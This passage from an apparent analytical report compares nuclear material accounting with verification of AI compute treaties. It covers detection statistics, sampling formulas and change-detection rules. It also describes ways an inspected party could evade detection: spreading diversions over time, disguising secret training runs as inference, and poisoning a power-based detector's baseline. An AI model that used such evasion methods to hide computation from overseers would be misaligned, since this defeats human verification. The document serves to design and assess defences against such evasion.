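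In the two-by-two game, a detection probability of 10% was enough to deter the inspectee. With α = 5%, this plant's material balance gives a 10% chance of detection only when the loss reaches 29 kg. If the gain and penalty don't depend on the amount taken, a state could take more than three significant quantities a year without being deterred by the balance alone.

### The figures at real plants

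The Rokkasho plant in Japan is designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that an annual balance there would detect a loss of plutonium with 95% probability, at a 5% false alarm rate, only if the loss reached 246 kg. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman 2005) revisits this estimate for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. Dividing 246 by 3.29 gives a σ of 75 kg, which is 1% of 7.5 tonnes, so the invented plant above is close to the real one.

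Miller used the IAEA's 1% figure, which the agency's 2022 glossary still gives. A modern plant may do better, but even cutting the error to a third would raise the detection probability for 8 kg only from 6% to 9%. To reach 95%, σ would have to fall to 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of the annual throughput.

According to Lyman, the IAEA once acknowledged that it couldn't meet its goal of detecting the loss of one significant quantity at such plants. It adopted a weaker goal based on the 3.3σ formula and later apparently dropped that too. He also argues that inspectors should accept more false alarms to improve the chance of detection, as airports do. This would help with medium-sized losses. Raising the false-alarm probability α from 5% to 20% raises the probability of detecting a 160 kg loss from 64% to 88%. But for an 8 kg loss, the detection probability is still only 23%, again barely more than the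 false-alarm probability.

Accounting is more likely to detect a theft at small plants. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* puts the typical inventory difference at 0.5–1% of throughput and concludes that a state with a pilot plant handling 80 tonnes of fuel a year could take 8 kg of plutonium over a year without detection. Such a plant handles about 800 kg of plutonium a year. If 0.5–1% stands for σ, the annual balance would detect the theft 26–64% of the time at α = 5%, a risk few governments would consider safe.

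Inspection models usually assume that an investigation soon shows whether an alarm was false, but at a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, this took years. By 1994 the plant's MUF had reached about 69 kg. Much of the missing plutonium was probably powder stuck inside the equipment, but the instrument that measured this powder had an uncertainty of about 15%, or 10 kg. Even if all 69 kg was there, the IAEA could not rule out the theft of a significant quantity from these measurements alone. It asked the operator to cut open the equipment, but the operator refused until the discrepancy became public. Cleaning out and replacing the equipment cost $100 million. In November 1996 the operator announced that MUF was below 10 kg, which could still have exceeded one significant quantity.

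The Tokai reprocessing plant measured less plutonium on arrival than reactors were supposed to have shipped. In 2003 Japan put the cumulative gap at 206 kg, almost 3% of all the plutonium the plant had processed. A few months later it attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to discarded fuel cladding and 29 kg to radioactive decay, which left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubts that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, since waste and cladding are among the hardest things to measure.

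### Spreading a loss over several balances

Since σ grows with the amount of material in a balance, the inspector might close the balance more often, but the inspectee can respond by taking a little in each period. Suppose the inspector divides a year into several balance periods, and the inspectee chooses how much to take in each, for a total of M. The inspector sees the MUF for every period and can use any alarm rule with an overall false-alarm probability of α. The outcome depends on whether an alarm occurs by the end of the year. This game is one of the two main statistical models in the survey by Avenhaus and colleagues, and Avenhaus and Jaech wrote about subdividing balances in 1981.

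The inspector can add up the MUFs. Each period's closing stock is the next period's opening stock, so every stock measurement during the year cancels out. The sum is the MUF for the whole year, with standard deviation σ, and its average rises by M however the inspectee spreads the loss. The inspector can therefore guarantee a detection probability of Φ(M/σ − z).

The inspectee can prevent the inspector from doing any better. Let Zᵢ be the MUF in period i, Z the sum over the year, and

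bᵢ = cov(Zᵢ, Z)/σ²,

where the covariance measures how strongly the two errors move together. The shares bᵢ add up to 1. Suppose the inspectee takes bᵢM in period i. Each balance can be split into two parts:

Zᵢ = bᵢZ + Rᵢ.

With normally distributed errors, the remainder Rᵢ is independent of Z. The theft raises Z by M on average, so it raises bᵢZ by an average of bᵢM, the amount the inspectee took in period i. The average of Rᵢ therefore stays at zero. Since the remainders have the same distribution with or without a theft, the best test is a threshold on Z alone. The value of the game is Φ(M/σ − z), the detection probability of a single annual balance.

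A plant with four quarterly balances illustrates the worst case. Suppose each quarter's receipts and shipments together have an error with a standard deviation of 5 kg, as does each stock measurement, and all the errors are independent. The variance of the annual balance is 4 × 25 for the flows plus 2 × 25 for the opening and closing stocks, or 150. Errors in the stock measurements between quarters cancel. The first quarter contributes its flow error and the opening stock error, so its share of the variance is 50/150, or a third. The fourth quarter also contributes a third, and the two middle quarters, which contribute only their flow errors, a sixth each. An inspectee who wants 30 kg therefore divides the theft in the same proportions, taking 10, 5, 5 and 10 kg. The annual balance detects this 79% of the time, and no other rule with the same α does better.

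Testing each period separately can reduce the chance of detection. For example, suppose a plant's annual balance has a σ of 10 kg and is the sum of two half-yearly balances with independent errors, each with a σ of 7.1 kg. If the inspector wants no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm in the year, each half-yearly test can have only about a 2.5% chance of one.

| How the inspectee takes 30 kg | One annual test | Two half-yearly tests |
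|---|---|---|
| All in one half-year | 91% | 99% |
| 15 kg in each half-year | 91% | 81% |

An inspectee who knows about the half-yearly tests will take 15 kg before each one. The inspector then does worse than with the annual test because each test covers only half of the loss and has a stricter threshold.

The IAEA also adds up MUF over several years, but this doesn't solve the problem either. A steady loss grows in proportion to the number of years, while σ grows only with the square root of that number if errors are independent from year to year. Even so, if a state took 8 kg every year from the 8-tonne plant, the total would take more than a thousand years to reach 3.3σ. If the errors are systematic, waiting doesn't improve the odds of detection at all.

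All this concerns the probability of detecting a theft by the end of the year. The annual test produces a result only then, when a theft may be almost twelve months old. The advantage of frequent balances is that they can reveal a large sudden loss much earlier.

### Sudden losses and near-real-time accounting

If the 8-tonne plant closes a balance every week and its 1% error is entirely systematic, the weekly σ is 1% of the 154 kg of plutonium it handles, or 1.5 kg. A state that takes 8 kg in one week takes 5.2 times σ, and the inspector almost certainly notices. Miller likewise found that weekly balances would be enough to reveal the sudden loss of a significant quantity at a large plant. But a state that spreads the 8 kg over 52 weeks takes only 0.15 kg each time, or a tenth of σ. Because the error is the same every week, the inspector can't distinguish this slow theft from a slightly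 miscalibrated tank. The inspector learns no more from 52 tests than from one, and the detection probability is again 6%.

Operators can't stop a large plant every week to measure everything in it. Lyman says a physical inventory takes about a week, including cleaning out the equipment. Cipiti, of Sandia National Laboratories, says existing plants can measure plutonium precisely only after shutting down and flushing it out of the equipment, which may happen months after a loss.

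Near-real-time accounting is meant to avoid the shutdown. The operator keeps up-to-date records of all nuclear material, including the uncertainty of each measurement, and gives the inspector access almost as soon as the data exist. Sellinschegg, Ikawa and colleagues (1983), in *Near Real Time Material Accountancy*, describe the method's two elements as frequent measurement of the material inside the running process and statistical analysis of the resulting series of balances. Most of the material sits in tanks whose contents the operator can measure. The operator has to estimate the material in the solvent-extraction equipment, where the plutonium separates from the uranium, because direct measurement did not seem possible there.

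Errors in the opening and closing stock estimates matter more as the periods get shorter, because they don't shrink with the length of the period as errors in receipts and shipments do. Suppose each weekly stock estimate at the 8-tonne plant has an independent error of 5 kg. The weekly σ then rises from 1.5 to 7.2 kg. A test with α = 5% every week would detect a sudden loss of 8 kg only 29% of the time and would raise two or three false alarms a year. If the inspector limits the chance of a false alarm to about 5% over the year, a weekly test would detect the loss about 2% of the time. Alarm rules that combine successive balances can do better, but the alarm comes later.

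Hakkila, Dietz and Shipley (1979), in *The Role of Near-Real-Time Accounting in International Safeguards for Reprocessing Plants*, thought that conventional and near-real-time accounting together might meet the IAEA's projected goals even at large plants. Dayem, Hakkila and colleagues (1982), in *Materials Loss-Detection Sensitivities Using Process-Grade Measurements at AGNS BNFP*, used data from trial runs with uranium at a plant in Barnwell, South Carolina. They calculated that hourly balances in selected areas of the plant could detect a one-day loss of 4 to 18 kg of uranium with 50% probability and a 2.5% false-alarm rate. With a single-threshold test, losses would have to be almost twice as large, from 7 to 33 kg, to be detected with 95% probability. These figures are for sudden losses from single areas, which is the favourable case for detection.

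Frey, Bakel and colleagues are much less hopeful about Rokkasho. In *A dissolver diversion scenario illustrating the value of process monitoring*, they report a low probability of detecting an 8 kg loss of plutonium there, even with the most optimistic near-real-time methods in use. The problem is worst at the start of the process, where the figures for incoming plutonium come from calculations of what happened in the reactor and are quite uncertain.

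A leak at the Thorp reprocessing plant in Britain tested this stage by accident. Solution containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium escaped from a feed pipe for about eight months before the plant's safeguards department noticed an anomaly in March 2005. Staff took another month to confirm a leak. In 2001 the operator and Euratom, the European safeguards authority, had described near-real-time accounting at Thorp as fully operational, a claim that Lyman calls a bluff. The leak's location suggests a milder explanation. The pipe led to the tank where the plant first measured incoming plutonium, so the lost solution probably never entered the balance for the rest of the process. The loss showed up only when the plant's measurements were compared with the amounts the reactors had declared. Still, nobody was trying to hide this loss of more than 20 significant quantities, and it went unnoticed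 for far longer than the one month the IAEA allows for separated plutonium.

### Checking the declared data

The balance test relies on the operator's figures being honest. An inspectee that steals plutonium can leave the books correct and hope the loss is mistaken for measurement error. Or it can falsify the books, for example by declaring an empty container full, so that the material unaccounted for (MUF) stays near zero. To catch falsified entries, inspectors measure some containers themselves and compare the results with the declarations.

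Suppose a store holds N containers with the same declared amount, x, in each. To remove a total of M by emptying containers, the inspectee has to empty at least D = M/x of them, rounded up. If the inspector picks n containers at random, each empty one escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N. All D escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this equal to the non-detection probability β and solving for n gives the IAEA's formula:

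n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up.

With 200 containers of 2 kg each, an inspectee who wants 8 kg must empty four. For a detection probability of 90%, β is 0.1, and its fourth root is 0.562. The inspector therefore needs to check 200 × (1 − 0.562), or about 87.5 containers, which rounds up to 88. An exact calculation for 88 containers gives a detection probability of 90.4%.

The inspectee may prefer to take a little material from many containers. The same formula applies, with D as the number of containers it has taken material from.

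| Amount taken from each container | Containers affected | Checks for 20% detection | Checks for 50% detection | Checks for 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kg (all of it) | 4 | 11 | 32 | 88 |
| 1 kg | 8 | 6 | 17 | 51 |
| 0.1 kg | 80 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

Inspectors need far fewer checks to detect small thefts from many containers, but each check has to be more precise. A quick radiation reading can show that a container is empty, while finding a 5% shortfall may require a chemical analysis. Inspectors therefore take rough measurements of many containers and precise measurements of a smaller random sample, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) explains. In this store, an inspector could take quick readings of 88 containers, use a better instrument on 51 of them and send samples from six to a laboratory. Using only the quick method would encourage small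 thefts from many containers, and analysing only six containers would encourage the theft of four whole ones.

The numbers hold only if a check always recognises a container that is short. If the laboratory recognises a 5% shortfall only half of the time, the inspector needs 12 analyses instead of six. Higher detection probabilities also require many more checks. Going from 90% to 99% in the search for empty containers raises the number from 88 to 137. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* gives 90–95% as the detection probability the IAEA has chosen for the most sensitive material.

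Sampling also fails if the inspectee can move material between visits. A state with two similar stores could empty four containers in one, borrow full ones from the other before the inspectors arrive, and return them in time for the next inspection. Both stores would pass because the inspectors would count the same plutonium twice. To prevent this, the IAEA inspects such facilities at the same time or close together, or relies on short-notice random inspections.

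## Can computing be accounted for like nuclear material?

Inspectors of a compute treaty could copy the material balance used for nuclear material. They would work out how much computing a data centre could have done, subtract what the operator can explain, and examine the remainder. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call this compute accounting. If declared work accounts for enough of the site's capacity, too little is left for a large secret training run.

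### The compute balance

The balance is

unexplained computing = (chips × hours − idle chip-hours) × achievable speed − declared workloads.

Each term has a rough counterpart in the accounts of a plant that handles plutonium.

| Compute balance | How inspectors could check it | Nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Chips × hours | Count the chips and check serial numbers | Number of batches received |
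| Achievable speed | Estimate it for each type of work | Plutonium in each batch |
| Declared workloads | Run parts of them again | Shipments |
| Idle time | Read power meters | Closing stock |
| Unexplained computing | Calculate it from the other terms | Material unaccounted for (MUF) |

An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so their average speed is lower. If a site has 100,000 such chips and they average 40% of their peak speed, it does 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, or about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day.

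In a 30-day month, the site has 72 million chip-hours. Suppose the chips are idle for 2 million of these and the operator declares a training run of 10^26 FLOP. At an achievable utilisation of 40%, the other 70 million chip-hours could have produced 1.008 × 10^26 FLOP, so 8 × 10^23 FLOP is unexplained, or less than 1% of the total. If the achievable utilisation is 41%, the unexplained amount is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about four times as much.

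Achievable speed is therefore the weakest term. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, hardware and program quality. An operator can finish the declared work early and use the spare hours for secret work if the inspector's estimate is too low, while an honest operator can't account for all of the site's capacity if it is too high. They say that training commonly reaches about 50%. At that figure, the same month of honest work would leave 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP unexplained. They suggest that inspectors help operators reach the assumed speed, although this would mean sharing technology with a rival.

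The declared workloads also need checking. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that each data centre keep a register of what its chips did. Inspectors would rerun some of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. The operator would then have to show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation.

Even honest declarations can be ambiguous, because training programs often repeat a calculation instead of fetching the stored result from slow memory. Developers usually leave these repeats out of their operation counts, but the repeats still use power that a meter records. An operator could therefore claim that some secret computing was repetition. An agreement could forbid repetition, but that would make legitimate training less efficient.

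### Where the match fails

Chips are easier to count than plutonium in solution because each is a separate item with a serial number. But a perfect count shows only that the chips are present, and their use is a flow that leaves no stock behind. Unused chip-hours cannot be kept and measured the next year, as unused plutonium can. The compute balance therefore has no opening stock, and its closing stock exists only in the records.

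Inspectors who doubt the balance also can't look for missing computing by having the equipment cleaned out, as was done for plutonium at Tokai. A full inventory check of a data centre reveals an earlier violation only if the chips' activity was recorded at the time or the secret run left some other trace.

Inspectors can take back stolen plutonium if they find it in time, but they cannot recover computing after a violation. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) points out that once a secret training run has produced a model, its owner can copy it undetectably and run it on consumer hardware.

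The amount of computing needed for a given capability also falls as algorithms improve, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb of a given design stays the same. Google's PaLM language model took about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train in 2022. DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 and is far better at mathematics and programming. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the second figure in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They expect models trained within a fixed computing limit to keep improving, so their draft treaty restricts research on algorithms as well as the size of training runs, and lets the parties change the limits.

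### How much computing, and how soon

The significant quantity of computing is the size of the smallest training run that the agreement most needs to detect. Proposals differ widely on that size. From October 2023 until its repeal in January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP (Rahman and Tajdari 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22 FLOP.

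The critical time is how long a hidden share of the site takes to reach the significant quantity:

critical time = significant quantity / (hidden share × the site's daily computing).

A state that steals plutonium still needs time to convert it into weapon components, but a secret training run produces the model directly. Inspectors therefore have to find the run before it ends, with enough time left to respond.

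| Significant quantity | Whole site | Hidden 10% | Hidden 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |

If the significant quantity is 10^25 FLOP and a site hides its use of 1% of its chips, or 1,000 chips, inspectors have about as long to detect the violation as the IAEA estimates for low enriched uranium, which is 3–12 months. If the site uses all its chips to break the agreement, they have three days, less than the 7–10 days for plutonium metal. If the significant quantity were 10^22 FLOP, periodic visits would almost always come too late.

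The draft treaty also allows groups of up to 16 H100-equivalent chips outside monitored sites. At 40% utilisation, one such group would take about five years to reach the ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP, but only 18 days to reach the approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP. The 16-chip limit therefore protects the ban much better than it protects the approval requirement.

Algorithmic progress shortens these times. Suppose the computing needed for a given capability halves every year. After three years, a model that once took 10^25 FLOP would take 1.25 × 10^24, and a hidden 1% share could train it in 36 days instead of 290. To keep detecting models of the same capability in time, inspectors would have to cut both the significant quantity and the critical time to one-eighth of their original values.

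### What a 1% error does

Suppose inspectors can measure a site's total computing with an error of 1%, and the operator secretly uses 1% of it for 289 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. The inspectors' chance of detecting this depends on whether the error changes from day to day.

Independent daily errors partly cancel, so over 289 days the error in the total has a standard deviation of √289 times 1% of a day's computing, or 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The hidden run is 17 times as large, so the balance would certainly reveal it. Inspectors would have a 95% chance of detecting it after 11 days, with a 5% false-alarm probability.

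A constant bias doesn't average out over time, as with the wrongly calibrated tank at a reprocessing plant. After 289 days, the computing left out by a meter that reads 1% low equals the amount the hidden run used. If inspectors know only that the bias has a standard deviation of 1%, their chance of detecting the run is 26%, however long they wait.

The hidden share would have to be about 3.3% of the site's computing to have a 95% chance of being detected. Using that share, a hidden program would reach 10^25 FLOP in 88 days. A treaty should therefore base its critical time on the largest share that could go undetected in the balance, which may be well above 1%.

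Comparing one week with another removes a constant bias, so inspectors might notice a sudden increase in unexplained computing. The comparison wouldn't help if the violation began before the first measurement or grew slowly.

### How much computing can a power meter reveal?

A 1% error would be very good for a balance based on electricity. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that an Nvidia A100 chip used between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mainly on the number format. Even when the inspector knows that the declared work uses 16-bit numbers, the energy per operation can vary from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules with the data and their location in memory. An operator can run the declared work on data that need little energy, claim that the data needed more, and use the difference for secret work.

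Let h be the share of the chip's capacity that declared work uses. The energy available for hidden work then allows a share of up to

h × (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 + 0.26.

Here 0.51 picojoules is the lowest measured energy per hidden operation, and 0.26 covers uncertainty about the chip's idle power. The hidden work must also fit into the unused capacity, 1 − h. It can use 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles at twice its peak 16-bit speed, so this second limit is 2(1 − h). The two limits meet at h = 0.42, where the operator could hide work equal to up to 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit capacity.

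This is an upper bound, because a single program may not be able to exploit every uncertainty at once. Kimpson and colleagues built a test program that hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity while using the same total energy as an honest run. The worst case on this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

Extra information lowers the bound a great deal. The hidden operations that used the least energy in the experiment multiplied zeros, which is useless for training. If the hidden work has to resemble the measured parts of a real language model, each operation uses at least 2.53 picojoules. If the inspector can also rerun the declared work and rule out a cold chip, the bound falls to 0.059. Rerunning the work lowers the bound this far only if the inspector knows the chip's clock speed, which no one can yet verify from outside.

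If the 0.059 bound applied to every chip at the illustrative site, the operator could still hide 10^25 FLOP in about 20 days. This comparison is rough because Kimpson and colleagues measured A100s and offer no bound for a whole facility. They also read energy from the chip's own counter. An external meter's calibration error would widen the bound.

### Shavit's plan to sample chips

Shavit's 2023 proposal relies on random sampling instead of measuring the whole flow. A chip's built-in software would save a fingerprint of the model in its memory at random moments, on average once every ten days. The developer would keep records showing how each training run produced its fingerprints. Inspectors would physically examine a random sample of chips, and one fingerprint from a forbidden run would be enough to expose that run.

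Suppose a state with 100,000 chips secretly uses some of them for a run of about 10^25 FLOP. If every chip works at its full speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, finishing in 30 days takes about 3,800 chips. Each has a 95% chance of saving at least one fingerprint in that time, so a randomly chosen chip exposes the run with probability 0.038 × 0.95, or 3.6%. To detect the run with probability p, inspectors need

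s = ln(1 − p)/ln(1 − 0.036)

chips. For p = 90%, this is about 63. The IAEA's formula for sampling containers gives almost the same answer, 64.

Spreading the run over a year would require only 314 chips, but inspectors would take a new sample every month. Shavit calculates that they would need 771 samples over the year, again about 63 every 30 days. The operator therefore gains almost nothing by using fewer chips for longer.

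The assumption of full speed is cautious, because at 40% utilisation the run would need two and a half times as many chips, and about 310 samples a year would be enough. But a fingerprint saved before the run passes the legal limit does not prove a violation. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs at least twice the limit, unless inspectors set a lower target.

The number of samples is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the run, so it rises from 771 to about 7,600 for a run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the 2025 draft treaty. Shavit also estimated how many inspectors would be needed to monitor 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, for runs of 10^25 FLOP. If each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

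These figures depend on fingerprints that an operator can't forge or suppress without leaving signs of tampering. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most verification methods still needed years of development, though physical access could replace some of them. In 2025 Baker and colleagues expected that states could get around on-chip methods until the technology improved considerably. They added methods that don't rely on the chip, such as external sensors that measure power and devices that intercept data between chips. Scher and colleagues would initially give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips.

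### Can sensors recognise training?

An agreement may forbid large training runs but allow inference, the use of models that already exist. Inspectors then need to know what kind of work the chips are doing. If sensors can recognise training on each chip, inspectors can add up the training hours and multiply by the highest plausible speed to get an upper limit on the computation used for training. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that power readings alone would probably not be enough to identify the type of work if a state was determined to hide it. Experiments in 2026 produced better results, mostly on single chips.

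Rahman and Tajdari used readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. Across nine types of chip, their program distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. When operators disguised training in ways the program had not seen before, accuracy on the hardest cases was 43–87%.

About 3% of readings from permitted work also looked like training. At that rate, one round of readings from 100,000 chips doing permitted work would flag about 3,000, three times the 1,000 chips in a hidden 1% share. The readings also pass through software that the operator controls, so the method needs tamper-resistant hardware to be reliable against a state.

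An external probe avoids this second problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped one around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, their program distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for AI models not used to develop it. Training was recognizable mainly because power dips briefly at the end of each step, when the chip updates the model's parameters.

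They also tested four disguises. The hardest to detect mixed inference with updates to a small set of added parameters. The program caught it 48–88% of the time, or at least 98% with an additional rule that looked for the power dip. The disguises reduced training speed by 28–69%. If the hidden 1% share at the illustrative site slowed by the same amount, it would take about 400 to 940 days to reach 10^25 FLOP instead of 290, so even an effective disguise would give inspectors more time.

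Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a chip's permitted work and flagged anything different, rather than learning what training looks like. This method detected at least 99.9% of training recordings, including those of five kinds of disguised training. It also found all 188 short episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds.

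The test used one H200 and a small model. The method also needs a clean recording of permitted work to start from. An operator who secretly trains a model while inspectors make that recording can cause the detector to accept training as normal. Adding 18 samples of training activity to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold reduced detection of one disguise to zero, without causing any alarms on permitted work.

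A single meter for a whole data centre would be cheaper than a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated such a meter. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use has a regular rhythm. In five-minute observations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

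Varying the amount of work in each step hid training in up to 73% of these observations. Over a whole day, the method still detected at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small training tests, the disguise also increased the computing needed to reach the same result by 93–267%.

These results apply to a site that devotes most of its power to the secret run. In the simulation, the main job accounts for 90% of the peak power of the AI work, and several small training runs continue in the background even when there is no secret run. A hidden 1% share would be smaller than these permitted background runs, so the simulation doesn't show that one meter could detect it.

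## How fast can a continuous sensor detect a violation without too many false alarms?

A continuous sensor leaves no gap between inspections, so the inspector no longer has to choose dates as in Derman's and Diamond's schedules. Detection still takes time because readings fluctuate even when the inspectee complies, and a small violation may change them by much less than they normally vary from hour to hour. The inspector has to collect readings until chance is no longer a good explanation for them.

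Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. In the basic model, readings are independent with standard deviation σ, and a violation raises their mean by δσ from an unknown moment onwards.

The simplest rule, the Shewhart chart of industrial quality control, raises an alarm when a single reading exceeds a fixed limit. With hourly readings and one false alarm a year on average, the limit is about 3.7 standard deviations (σ) above the normal average. If a violation raises the average by 0.5σ, each reading has only a 0.07% chance of exceeding the limit, and detection takes 58 days on average. The rule is slow because it ignores readings that are high but below the limit.

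### Page's cumulative sum

In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from successive readings. His cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, has four steps:

1. Express each reading as z, the number of standard deviations above normal.
2. Give it the score δ(z − δ/2). This is the logarithm of how much more likely the reading is under a violation than under compliance.
3. Add the score to a running sum, and reset the sum to zero if it becomes negative.
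4. Raise an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold h.

For a shift of 0.5σ, the score is 0.5z − 0.125. Five readings might give the following sums.

| Reading (z) | Score | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| −0.95 | −0.60 | 0 (reset) |
| 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The reset prevents months of compliance from building up a large negative sum, which a violation would have to cancel before it could trigger an alarm. As a result, the sum always equals the total score since whichever starting date gives the highest total. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes this as estimating the unknown start of the change from the data.

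The score averages −0.125 an hour while the inspectee complies and +0.125 during a violation. A threshold of about 7.0 gives one false alarm a year. At +0.125 an hour, the sum would take 56 hours to reach the threshold, but the resets limit how far early low readings can lower it, so detection takes about 48 hours on average, compared with 58 days for the single-reading rule.

A lower threshold speeds up detection but causes more false alarms. Xie and colleagues simulated a record in which the average rises by 0.1σ at reading 500. With a threshold of 2, the rule detected the change 60 readings later, but a threshold of 1 would have raised a false alarm at reading 112. Even the threshold of 2 would cause a false alarm about every 37 days if the readings were hourly.

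### Lorden's criterion

In *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, Lorden (1971) considered alarm rules with an average time between false alarms of at least γ. Among these, he looked for the rule with the shortest worst-case average detection delay. The worst case is taken over every possible starting time for the violation and every possible series of readings before it.

Lorden proved that Page's rule is nearly optimal by this criterion when false alarms are rare. In 1986 Moustakides proved that it is exactly optimal for any γ, as *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) recounts. When γ is large, the delay is approximately

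ln(γ) / information per reading,

with γ measured in readings. The information per reading is the average score during a violation, which is δ²/2 for a shift of δσ. Halving the shift therefore makes detection take four times as long.

With hourly readings and one false alarm a year, γ is 8,760 and its logarithm is 9.08. A shift of 0.5σ carries 0.125 units of information per reading, so the approximation gives 9.08/0.125, or about 73 hours. For a shift of 0.1σ, the information is 0.005 and the delay is about 76 days.

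These figures are too high because the approximation corresponds to a threshold of ln(γ), which is stricter than necessary. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) notes that this threshold guarantees the false-alarm limit. For a shift of 0.1σ, it would allow only one false alarm in 200 years. An inspector who accepts one false alarm a year can lower the threshold from 9.1 to 3.9.

Exact formulas exist for a sensor that records continuously, and Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, restate them. The average time between false alarms is

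(2/δ²)(e^h − h − 1),

and the average delay is

(2/δ²)(e^(−h) + h − 1).

The inspector chooses h so that the first expression equals γ, then calculates the delay from the second. The results are also approximately correct for hourly readings if the inspector adjusts the threshold slightly.

| Shift in the average reading | Delay, logarithmic approximation | Delay, exact formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 18 hours | 15 hours |
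| 0.5σ | 73 hours | 48 hours |
| 0.25σ | 12 days | 6 days |
| 0.1σ | 76 days | 24 days |
| 0.05σ | 303 days | 58 days |

An average of one false alarm a year is a looser standard than the 5% annual chance used earlier for material balances. The time to a false alarm is roughly exponentially distributed, so the chance of at least one in any given year is 63%. To reduce this to 5%, the inspector has to set γ at 19.5 years, which raises the detection delays to 72 hours for a shift of 0.5σ and 48 days for one of 0.1σ.

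*State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) calls Lorden's criterion overly pessimistic because it assumes the worst possible readings before the change. That assumption makes little difference to Page's rule, because detection is slowest when a violation starts with the sum at zero, and the sum is usually near zero anyway. For a shift of 0.5σ, an inspectee who can see the sum and starts violating when it is at zero gains only about four hours before detection over one who starts at a random time.

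### Why small diversions still succeed

A continuous sensor could detect a theft at the 8-tonne plutonium plant much more easily than an annual balance can. Suppose the plant could close a balance every hour, with independent errors that add up to a standard deviation of 80 kg over a year. The hourly standard deviation, σ, would be 80/√8,760, or about 0.85 kg. If a state took 8 kg within one hour, that hour's reading would rise by more than 9σ and trigger an immediate alarm.

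If the state spread the theft over a day, each reading would rise by 0.39σ. Detecting a rise of that size takes about three days on average, but by then the theft is over and the sum has probably drifted back towards zero. If the state spread the theft over a year, the average time to an alarm would fall only from 365 to 342 days, and the inspector could hardly distinguish such an alarm from a false one. The annual balance is no better at detecting a loss of this size.

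A violation that stops before detection also falls outside Lorden's criterion, which assumes that the change lasts. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* warns that the usual criteria may be unsuitable for temporary changes if late detection has serious consequences. A full inventory check can still find a large theft of plutonium after the sensor's readings return to normal, because the material is still missing.

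Page's rule also requires the inspector to choose the size of shift to look for. A rule tuned to a shift of 0.5σ gives any violation smaller than 0.25σ a negative average score, so the sum tends to fall even during the violation.

| Rule tuned to | Delay for a 0.5σ shift | Delay for a 0.1σ shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 2.0 days | 57 days |
| 0.1σ | 3.5 days | 24 days |

Tuning the rule to the smaller shift is safer, since it detects the larger shift a day and a half later but the smaller one a month sooner. The inspector can instead test all plausible shifts at once and use the one that fits best. Xie and colleagues point out that the inspector then usually can't just update a running sum, so in practice the calculation covers only a window of recent readings.

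Detecting small shifts also requires a very accurate baseline. Suppose an inspector uses a rule tuned to detect a shift of 0.1σ, but the sensor reads 0.05σ higher than the inspector assumes. Readings without a violation then have an average score of zero, and false alarms come about every two months instead of once a year. If the sensor reads 0.05σ too low, a violation of 0.1σ takes two months to detect instead of 24 days.

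As with weekly material balances, more frequent readings add little if they share the same error. Lai extended the theory to readings that depend on earlier ones. The delay is still the logarithm of γ divided by an information rate, but the rate must account for this dependence.

### Saving on readings

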